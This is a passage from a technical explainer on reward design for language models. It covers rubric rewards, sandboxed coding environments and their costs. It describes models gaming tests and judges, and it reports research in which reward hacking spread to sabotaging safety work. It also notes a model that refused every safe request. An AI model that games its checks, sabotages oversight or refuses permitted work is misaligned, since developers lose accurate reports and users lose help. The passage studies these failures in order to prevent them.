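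An instruction to choose the less harmful answer leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted tighter control, so they split a sample safety policy into yes-or-no propositions. One is that the answer contains a short apology, and another is that it criticises the user's values. Rules then rank the combinations. If the model should refuse a request, the best answer apologises briefly and declines, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer with forbidden content ranks last. A judge estimates how probable it is that each proposition is true, and

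total reward = reward model's score + sum of (weight × probability).

The reward model in this formula had learned only from comparisons of helpfulness. The researchers fitted the weights to machine-written answers whose correct order followed from the rules, which took a few minutes on a laptop. They labelled only 518 answers by hand, to refine the judge's instructions. Human evaluators who knew the policy well then compared three models:

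| Reward used in training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety comparisons added | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules struck the better balance, with an F1 score (which is high only if both percentages are) of 97.1, against 91.7 for human safety data. The first model trained on the human data refused every safe request in the test, because the data had too few comparisons in which a needless refusal lost. The researchers had to add such examples to get a usable baseline. Rules avoid this problem because they penalise a needless refusal whenever the policy writes one.

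The method needs a capable judge. Four judges, from smallest to largest, marked the propositions with 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% accuracy. Mu and colleagues expected rules to be harder to write for some tasks, such as assessing the quality of an essay. They suggested using human comparisons to judge coherence and a rule to forbid slang.

OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, used criteria specific to each prompt. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues report in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that it has 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Such rubrics had mostly been used to grade finished models, but Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used them as the reward in reinforcement learning.

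### Writing the criteria

One of their published examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too fast is risky. A language model read the question and the reference answer and wrote seven criteria, shortened here:

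| Criterion | Category |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula for a full correction | Essential |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | Important |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important |
| Says that the blood values indicate severe acidosis | Optional |
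| Does not mention the risks of rapid correction when giving the full dose | Pitfall |

The second criterion works because it contains the answer. A judge can check "recommends about 150 mEq" without knowing any medicine, whereas "recommends a safe dose" would require the judge to work out what is safe. Similarly, in *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) told their rubric-writing model that a criterion should say that the answer names Ottawa as Canada's capital, not just that it names the capital. They also asked for yes-or-no criteria that each test one thing. If a criterion requires two facts, the judge has no good mark for an answer that gives only one.

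Criteria should not overlap either. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that correlated criteria distort the total score. In the bicarbonate rubric, the first and fourth criteria both test the calculation, so an answer that gives the right dose without showing the working loses marks twice.

Pitfalls describe mistakes that a model is likely to make. Gunjal and colleagues give them a positive weight and say that they phrase them positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that an answer earns the marks by avoiding the mistake. But the pitfall above is worded as the mistake itself. A judge who read it literally would mark it as met when the answer left out the risks, and the formula would reward the omission. A developer can catch such errors before training by scoring two answers for each pitfall, one that makes the mistake and one that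 avoids it.

A rubric can also inherit errors from its source. The question in another published example is how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect whether substances dissolve. An important criterion requires the answer to explain what immulcifiers do, so an answer that pointed out the mistake might lose marks.

A rubric can also start from a comparison between two answers instead of a reference answer. *OpenRubrics* (2025) drafts criteria by contrasting the answer that won a comparison with the one that lost, and keeps the criteria only if they lead to the same choice. A team that already has preference data can use this method to find out what its raters cared about.

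### Turning marks into a reward

The judge marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues combine the marks as

reward = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights,

with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, the weights add up to 2.9. An answer that misses only the important criterion earns 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 2.2, so its reward is 2.2/2.9, or 0.76.

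| Only criterion missed | Reward |
|---|---|
| Optional | 0.90 |
| Important | 0.76 |
| Pitfall (the answer makes the mistake) | 0.69 |
| Essential | 0.66 |

Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. This does not affect the advantages under GRPO, because all the answers in a group share one rubric and any common scale cancels out. A criterion that every answer in the group meets, or that every answer misses, also cancels out, so the policy learns only from criteria on which its answers differ. The drafting instructions in *Chasing the Tail* therefore call for rubrics on which the model fails about half the criteria.

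The same arithmetic limits the effect of the weights. Suppose eight answers all meet the essential and important criteria and avoid the pitfall, and two of them also meet the optional criterion. Those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, the same advantages as if the optional criterion had been essential. Weights matter only when answers differ on several criteria at once, because they then determine which differences count for more.

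Partial credit also produces fewer ties than a pass-or-fail reward. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite search queries. With a binary reward, scores differed within only 6.5% of the groups of eight rewrites of the same query. That rose to 44% with a reward that combined a four-part rubric and a graded measure of the search results, though part of the increase came from the graded measure rather than the rubric.

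### Adding up the marks or giving one score

Adding up marks lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. The weights in the bicarbonate rubric total 5.3. An answer that shows all the working and explains the risks but recommends 500 mEq misses one essential criterion and scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A short answer that recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but omits the calculation, would be much better for a patient, yet it scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49.

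Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric, with the category labels, and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This left the weighting of each failure to the judge, and it gave the best results overall. But it made low scores harder to explain, because a single rating doesn't show which criterion lowered it. They think the choice depends on the application.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that summing the marks for each criterion could seriously worsen a model's answers. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score, based on physicians' criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the same criteria, changing how the marks were combined affected how much the answers worsened in medicine and dialogue, and partly in science, while changing the weights, the judge or the KL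 penalty did not.

A developer who sums the criterion scores can still make the critical criteria binding, for instance by setting the reward to zero if the answer misses any of them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with such vetoes. The policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all get zero reward, so the rule works best for criteria that the policy already meets some of the time.

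Finer adjustments to the weights seem to matter much less. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that different ways of weighting and grouping the same marks did not consistently improve the judging of answers. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains models to use tools safely, fixed weights did about as well as weights the judge wrote for each task, or slightly better. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the category labels, the trained model scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the choice of criteria made more difference than their labels.

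Criteria with equal weights can still affect the total score unequally, because some systems replace yes-or-no marks with the probability that the judge assigns to "yes". Suppose the judge gives 0.95 to an answer that meets one criterion and 0.05 to an answer that misses it, but gives 0.60 and 0.40 for another criterion. The judge is right about both, but meeting the first criterion instead of missing it adds 0.90 to the total, while meeting the second adds only 0.20. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) analyses this effect and proposes clipping each score before summing. Rounding each score to yes or no also removes the imbalance, but it discards information about how uncertain the judge was.

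### What rubrics added in training

For their main comparison of rubric sources, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. They tested the results on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts, using the physicians' rubrics:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
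| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Synthetic rubrics, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Synthetic rubrics, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |

All three rubric runs used the single overall rating, not the weighted sum. A rubric written from the prompt alone helped about as much as showing the judge a reference answer. Using the reference answer to write the rubric added about four more points.

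The physicians' rubrics did no better than synthetic ones. The 1.1-point difference is too small to rank them, since another run with synthetic rubrics from the same model, also based on reference answers, scored 37.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model also wrote usable rubrics. Without reference answers, its rubrics led to a score of 31.9%, compared with 34.2% for GPT-4o's. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

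HealthBench favours this kind of training because it also scores answers by rubric. Gunjal and colleagues partly address this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A separate model trained on science rubrics scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's rating alone.

In the experiment, using a rubric worked better than asking the same judge for a rating. None of the baselines was a reward model trained on comparisons, so the experiment does not show whether rubrics improve on RLHF. That would require testing the two directly against each other.

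Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. Gunjal and colleagues had judges of different sizes score good answers and deliberately damaged versions of them. The rubric improved every judge's accuracy, and the smallest judges gained most. A developer scoring millions of answers may therefore be able to use a cheaper judge.

### Why errors among the best answers matter most

*Chasing the Tail* gives a theoretical reason to care about how a rubric scores very good answers. Because the best possible policy weights answers by exp(*r*/β), the highest scores have by far the most influence. To see which scoring mistakes this makes harmful, Zhang and colleagues measure an answer's true quality by its rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. They then consider a reward that can misorder the answers but still spreads its scores evenly from 0 to 1.

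Under these assumptions, the KL divergence is the same whatever mistakes the reward makes. The average true quality after training is

∫ *q*(*u*) × exp(*u*/β) d*u* / (β × (exp(1/β) − 1)),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and *q*(*u*) is the true quality of an answer that scores *u*. With β = 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of the starting model's answers make up 63% of what the best policy writes, and the lower-scoring half make up less than 1%. The formula then gives:

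| Reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 |
| Every answer in the right order | 0.90 |
| Worse half in reverse order | 0.90 |
| Better half in reverse order | 0.60 |

Reversing the worse half of the answers barely reduces the gain, because the policy has nearly stopped writing them, but reversing the better half removes three-quarters of it. The KL divergence after training is 1.30 nats in all three cases, so a developer tracking only this number would not notice the difference.

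A short list of yes-or-no criteria works poorly in this part of the range, because a good answer and an excellent one may both meet every criterion and tie. To separate such answers, Zhang and colleagues collect answers from stronger models, score them with the current rubric, and take the two that score highest. A language model then looks for what distinguishes the two and adds it to the rubric, and the process repeats. In one medical example, two strong answers tied until the model added a criterion for stating that urgent imaging is required to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them had done.

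An ordinary reward model could also learn from stronger models' answers, but it may pick up their style along with their substance. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 such answers to a reward model's training data, the resulting policy was no better. They note that other teams have succeeded with millions. A rubric can include the requirement for imaging without rewarding the stronger model's style.

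To test the method, they trained an 8-billion-parameter base model with GRPO. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same base model. "Good" and "great" pairs came from a weaker and a stronger version of Google's Gemini:

| Training | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the stronger Gemini's answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
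| Rubric written from the prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs from several models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The figures are win rates. Refinement also delayed over-optimisation. In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained on the unrefined rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics maintained their quality for much longer.

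GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates mainly show how well a rubric captured GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench's physician-written criteria provide some independent support, since the score rose from 30.0% with the unrefined rubrics to 35.1% with the most refined ones.

Even after refinement, the rubrics were far from reliable at comparing strong answers. With ties counted as errors, refinement raised agreement with GPT-4.1's choice from 40.3% to 47.9% on pairs written by Qwen3-8B, and from 66.2% to 69.8% on weaker answers from the base model. The gain was larger on the strong answers, as the theory predicts.

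### When a rubric misses the point

A language model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone may miss what matters in a good answer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference. They chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer looked more impressive because it was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Judges then had to pick the better answer with no rubric, with one they had generated themselves, or with the experts':

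| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. Human rubrics beat generated ones by 22 to 28 points for all seven models in this comparison, and by about 27 points for most of them. The gap was not much smaller for the stronger models among the seven, though even stronger models have appeared since.

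Using more compute did not help either. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of four. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two of the human criteria, well above its result with a full generated rubric. Five rubric-generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and most of the criteria they generated matched none of the experts'. Some of those extra criteria may have been reasonable, but they gave the judge many minor points to count.

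In two of the cases that *RubricBench* describes, the generated rubric reversed the verdict. One user asked for code to convert every possible SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The experts' rubric required the answer to acknowledge that covering all cases is unrealistic and to state which ones it would handle. The generated rubric required particular software libraries and treated "all cases" as a requirement. Under it, an honest partial solution failed and code falsely presented as complete passed. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The generated rubric passed an answer that assumed 3% and failed one that asked for the rate.

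These results seem to conflict with *Rubrics as Rewards*, where synthetic rubrics trained a model as well as physicians' rubrics did. The difference is probably due to reference answers. In the medical experiment, the model that wrote the best synthetic rubrics had seen a good answer, while the models in *RubricBench* had only the prompt. Removing the reference answers lowered the score in the medical experiment by about four points. The method that recovered the most expert criteria in *RubricBench* also had help from people, who gave it general criteria to start from.

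In *RubricBench*, generated rubrics did little to improve DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on safety questions. The model was right 33.8% of the time without a rubric, 31.3% with one kind of generated rubric and 38.8% with another, while human-written rubrics raised its accuracy to 95%. The generated rubrics often left out the requirement to refuse. A poor rubric can be worse than none, but the drop to 31.3% is only weak evidence of this, because it amounts to two answers out of about 80.

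Training results provide stronger evidence. In *Chasing the Tail*, reinforcement learning on unrefined rubrics produced a worse model for general and health prompts than imitating a stronger model's answers did, but a much better one for finance. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained on summed marks. *RubricArmor* (2026) points to one cause, generated rubrics that omit an essential criterion. A poor answer can then earn full marks, and training makes such answers more common.

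Judges make mistakes even with a good rubric. Using the experts' criteria, the best judge in *RubricBench* was right only about 85% of the time. One judge marked an answer as failing the requirement for complete code, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Another marked both answers as failing a compulsory criterion and chose the one that met more of the other criteria. When two answers met every criterion, a judge added a criterion of its own to choose between them. Separate marks for each criterion would reveal the first two errors, which an overall score hides.

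Developers can find many of these faults before training. Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, asked experts to grade about 100 examples and explain each grade. They turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, then checked the judge's scores against expert labels they had held back. They required the rubric to rank strong examples above weak ones before they would train on it. A developer's test examples should include answers that generated rubrics tend to score wrongly, such as a justified refusal, a request for missing information, and a polished answer with one serious error.

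## Building environments for long tasks

Reward models and judges with rubrics both evaluate a finished answer. When a model works for an hour with tools, that answer may be a single line reporting that a bug is fixed. To check that claim, developers have to give the model real software to work on and inspect the software afterwards.

### Why comparing final answers is not enough

In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) reproduces Microsoft AI's figures for a million attempts from one day of a production training run. A turn is one step in which the model writes something or uses a tool:

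| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A rater can compare two answers from the first row in a few minutes. Two software attempts together contain about 500 turns, so comparing them at ten seconds per turn would take about 83 minutes. A rater who read only the closing messages might find them identical even if only one program works. Training on such choices would reward convincing reports, much as the hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study rewarded convincing wrong answers.

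Comparing two attempts also shows only which is better, and both may have left the software broken. Running the software shows whether it works. Chowdhery (2025), of the US company Reflection AI, calls this execution feedback in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Coding*. Chowdhery thinks the hard part is turning occasional correct answers into reliable behaviour across a whole engineering workflow.

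### The parts of an environment

An environment needs a starting state, tools, a task, a way to score the result and a way to reset everything for the next attempt. For software tasks, the starting state is usually an image, a saved copy of a computer's files, including the code and everything needed to run it. The system loads the image into a sandbox, an isolated computer where the model can run commands without affecting anything outside.

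*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's platform, which offers four kinds of sandbox. The simplest runs a single function and keeps no state between runs. The most complete emulates a whole computer with any operating system. Developers can therefore avoid running a full machine when a task only needs a short calculation.

Resetting the environment matters because GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. If one attempt started with files left by an earlier one, its reward would partly reflect a better starting point.

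Suppose the task is to fix a billing program that crashes when a customer who subscribed on 31 January is due to renew in February. A typical design works like this:

1. Developers take the repository as it was just before a programmer fixed the bug, and save it as an image. They set aside tests that failed before the fix and passed after it, along with older tests that the program should still pass.
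2. The system starts a sandbox from the image and gives the model the customer's bug report.
3. The model searches the files, reproduces the crash, edits the code and runs the program again. The sandbox keeps its changes from one turn to the next.
4. When the model stops or runs out of time, the system runs all the tests. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
5. The system repeats this with fresh sandboxes until it has a group of attempts, say eight, for GRPO to compare.

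Because GRPO treats every token in an attempt alike, it rewards an hour of false starts as much as the edit that fixed the bug. It also needs a whole group of attempts at each task, so hard tasks take a lot of computing time. Eight attempts of 93 minutes add up to 12.4 hours. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups contain a success, so the system runs roughly 160 hours of attempts for each group the model can learn from.

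Partial credit gives the model something to learn from when every attempt fails. Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in good results, reports steady improvement in its simulated office tasks after it introduced more frequent rewards. Together with supervised fine-tuning, the training raised success on new tasks of the same kind by 17.3 percentage points. The gains on three outside benchmarks were 9.6, 5.3 and 3.5 points. These smaller gains are more informative, because a model can learn patterns specific to one set of simulated offices.

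### Details that change what the model learns

Infrastructure that seems unrelated to the reward can alter it. Large training systems often interrupt attempts, for instance when a machine fails. *DeepSeek-V4* points out that restarting interrupted attempts from scratch favours short ones. If each minute carries a 1% risk of interruption, a 10-minute attempt finishes about 90% of the time and a 90-minute attempt only about 40%, so the policy would train on too many short attempts. DeepSeek saves every token as the model writes it and resumes from the last one saved. It also logs each command with its result. After an interruption, the system replays the logged results, because running the commands again could, for example, charge the same customer twice.

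Penalizing long attempts can teach a model to give up. Reflection AI penalized its model Beam for unnecessary tokens. In Marshall (2026), *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, the company's technology chief, Ioannis Antonoglou, warns that a model trained with a naive penalty "will just learn to not solve the task". Suppose success has a reward of 1, each attempt has a token penalty of 0.1, and the model succeeds 5% of the time. The average reward is then −0.05 for trying and about 0 for giving up at once. At a success rate of 60%, the average reward for trying is 0.5. Antonoglou's solution was to use a very large amount of reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to be both successful and brief. Another option is to penalize only successful attempts, which makes trying worthwhile at any success rate above zero.

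### Learning from consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the broader case for environments, which is that human judgement limits what a model can learn. For example, an expert may rate a model's health advice before anyone has followed it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. If the model finds a better strategy that experts underrate, training on their ratings discourages that strategy.

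"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes "grounded" rewards, which are based on the effects of the model's actions. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. The paper's main example of learning by experience is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand human proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks each step.

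AlphaProof's goal is unusually clear, because a proof is either valid or not. For a health assistant, someone has to decide which measurements to reward and how much weight to give each. If the reward is based on steps, the assistant can earn more by sending a user with an injured ankle out for a walk. Silver and Sutton partly address this problem by proposing a reward function that selects signals according to the user's goal, such as steps, sleep and heart rate for "improve my fitness". The selection is then corrected over time based on the user's satisfaction.

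That proposal makes human approval the final standard again. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals even includes "likes", which resemble the thumbs-up votes that probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic. But the timing of approval matters, because a user who has baked a cake and tasted it knows more than an expert who has only read the recipe. Silver and Sutton count that user's report as grounded. Their argument is a strong case for asking people after they have seen the results, but someone still has to choose what to reward. In the billing example, the test results are real consequences of the model's edits, but a developer decided which consequences to test.

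### How much computing this takes

As the ratios for DeepSeek-R1 and Beam showed, reinforcement learning has overtaken pretraining in some models. Lambert gives the GPU-hours behind those ratios, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour:

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | more than 1.7 times |
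| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

Beam's figure comes from 10,500 chips running for four weeks. The ratios overstate the growth in actual calculation, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses the chips less fully than pretraining does. They also cover all reinforcement learning, including short mathematics problems. Still, an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Lambert reproduces, also shows rapid growth at the largest companies. It puts post-training and reinforcement learning at 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024, and pretraining at 7%, down from 67%. Kourabi and Patel (2026), at the same firm, credit the growth in reinforcement learning with major gains in capability.

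Beam made more than 100 million attempts in those four weeks, or at most about four GPU-minutes per attempt. An attempt can last much longer than four minutes because one GPU serves many attempts at once.

The sandboxes also need ordinary processors. Marshall reports that Reflection AI used about 1.3 billion sandboxes, counting tests and experiments, and up to 883,006 virtual processors at a time. One DeepSeek cluster runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. SemiAnalysis notes that slow start-up delays every attempt and that a model's unexpected behaviour can use up a sandbox's resources. Developers therefore have to distinguish crashes the model caused from other crashes, or the reward will penalise the model for both.

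### Who makes environments and what they cost

AI companies build many environments themselves and buy others from data companies such as Surge AI. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, also runs a public collection of free environments called the Environments Hub. In *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues describe using environments from this collection to train and test a model with 106 billion parameters.

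Prices for environments are mostly private, and the clearest public figures are for computing. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that Reflection AI pays roughly $150 million a month to rent one computing site. That rent may also cover work other than Beam, so it gives only an order of magnitude. Spread over 100 million attempts, one month's rent comes to $1.50 per attempt, close to Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 for a human comparison. But a reward model can apply what it learned from a comparison to millions of new answers, while every new attempt in an environment costs more money.

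The labour is harder to price. Someone has to assemble the starting state, write the task and the tests, and confirm that it is possible to pass the tests without cheating. A buyer should also ask who repairs an environment when a model finds a flaw in it.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Tests check only part of what a task requires. A model can pass by handling only the tested cases or by interfering with the checking process. The risk is greatest on hard tasks. If seven of eight attempts are honest but fail, and the eighth passes through a shortcut, GRPO reinforces only the shortcut.

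Developers can remove the easiest shortcuts by keeping the scoring tests out of the sandbox until the model has finished, then running them in a fresh copy of the sandbox. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI also uses a fixed model as a judge. Where developers have enabled it, the judge reviews attempts that passed the automatic checks and can reject them before they earn a reward.

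Suppose 20% of attempts solve the task and another 10% pass by cheating, so a third of passes are false. A judge that catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly rejects 5% of the real solutions would reduce the false share to 5%. But the policy would still earn rewards for the cheats the judge misses, and training could make those more common.

The system also has to handle requests that the judge fails to answer. Reflection AI can set the system to count the attempt as a failure after several retries. Honest solutions then sometimes go unrewarded, which slows learning. Accepting passes that the judge hasn't reviewed would be riskier, because the policy might learn to produce attempts that the judge cannot process.

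To measure cheating, a developer can include tasks that have no honest solution, for example because two tests require opposite results. Any pass on such a task must come from a flaw in the scoring or from tampering. The developer can also have a second model read the policy's reasoning as it works. Lambert cites an OpenAI estimate that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored model.

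### What else a model learns from cheating

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published evidence that cheating on software tests can spread to other kinds of misbehaviour, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The team first trained models on factual information about reward hacks, then ran reinforcement learning in environments that such hacks could exploit. The models reliably learned to exploit them, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, summarise the study in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*.

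One explanation is that a language model can imitate many kinds of character, and training strengthens whichever character best fits the rewarded behaviour. A character who cheats on tests may also deceive people. In the same study, the researchers reduced the wider misbehaviour with a version of inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions ask for the bad behaviour. This fits the explanation, because a model that cheats when told to is following instructions, so the reward gives less support to a dishonest character.

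The models learned about the hacks beforehand, so the study is better evidence of what happens after a model starts cheating than of how often ordinary training leads to cheating. Models that have read recent web text may already know about such hacks, though. Inoculation also does not fix the reward, and a model that earned its reward by cheating has still not learned the task. A team that discovers cheating in a training run should fix the environment and test the model's honesty outside programming before using it.

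### Environments for conduct

If rewarding bad behaviour in one area can affect behaviour in other areas, rewarding good behaviour might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with simulated conversations instead of workplaces with tools. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. A language model wrote difficult situations, each combining a trait with a domain. One engineering situation tests whether a model would introduce a risky firmware update in stages. Each conversation came with criteria describing a good response and the mistakes to avoid.

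They then replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and compared the result with a model that had trained on the ordinary mix for the same amount of computing. Other versions changed which conversations went in or what the reward favoured:

| Conversations in the 5% | Reward | Result against the ordinary mix |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 outside tests, by 9.1 points on average across all 53 |
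| Health only | Beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 tests, by 11.3 points on average across all 19 |
| No health or science | Beneficial traits | Gains on health tests similar to those of the first version |
| All domains | General helpfulness | No significant gain on 10 representative tests |

The version in the last row is the most useful control. It used the same conversations as the first version, which improved significantly on seven of those 10 tests, so the difference came from what the reward favoured. The effect also extended beyond the training topic. The health-only version trained on no extra programming examples, but its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A score of 0.400 out of 1 still means a great deal of cheating, so this training does not replace better tests.

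Some of the improvement came with more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusals don't explain most of the effect, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions both models answered. It also matched or beat the comparison model on tests of science, mathematics, programming and instruction following.

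A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. The trained model won 14 of the 16 tests built from real users' conversations, but its average gain on them was only 3.6 points, well below the overall average. The smaller gain could also be because these tests measure different things. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not rule out that recognising tests contributed to the model's improvement.

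The trained model's behaviour was harder to make worse. When a prompt told both models to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful advice helped both about equally. The trained model also resisted later fine-tuning on bad medical advice better than a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. That comparison can't separate the effect of the traits from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

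All these results come from OpenAI's models, and many of the tests are OpenAI's own. OpenAI also chose the traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues write in their summary for OpenAI's alignment blog that deciding which values AI should have requires "societal deliberation and collective input". The choice matters more if training makes traits hard to remove, because mistakes would then be hard to undo.

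## Checking whether a rubric is being gamed

A model can earn marks on a rubric without writing a better answer, just as it can pass software tests without doing the task. Sometimes the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. Other times the judge marks every criterion correctly, but the rubric omits something important, so a poor answer still scores well. A better judge can make the first fault less common but cannot supply a missing criterion, so developers need to test for the two faults separately.

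### Measuring undeserved marks

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and a single judge scored the answers during training. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the model's answers to 300 test prompts. The panel's scores did not affect training. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference between their scores came from the judging.

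The researchers ran the experiment in each subject once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, the open model GPT-OSS-120B. On the starting model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%. In science, the figures were 76% and 92%.

To track gaming, they looked at the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one:

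exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the new credits have a total weight of 20 and all three panel judges reject credits weighing 8, the rate is 40%. A credit that only two judges reject does not count as rejected, which keeps the estimate conservative.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
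| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A starting rate of 39% is consistent with a judge that is right 83% of the time. Suppose an answer meets 25 of 100 criteria, and the judge misses 7 of the 25 and wrongly credits 10 others. It has marked 83 criteria correctly, but 10 of the 28 credits it gave, or 36%, are undeserved.

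The rate can also rise because real progress slows. If the judge gives 30 undeserved new credits in every interval while deserved ones fall from 47 to 16, the rate goes from 39% to 65% with no increase in gaming. So developers should also look at the scores. With the weak judge in medicine, the training score kept rising to the end of the run. The panel's score rose from 25% to 38% by step 250, then stopped improving and was 36% at step 450.

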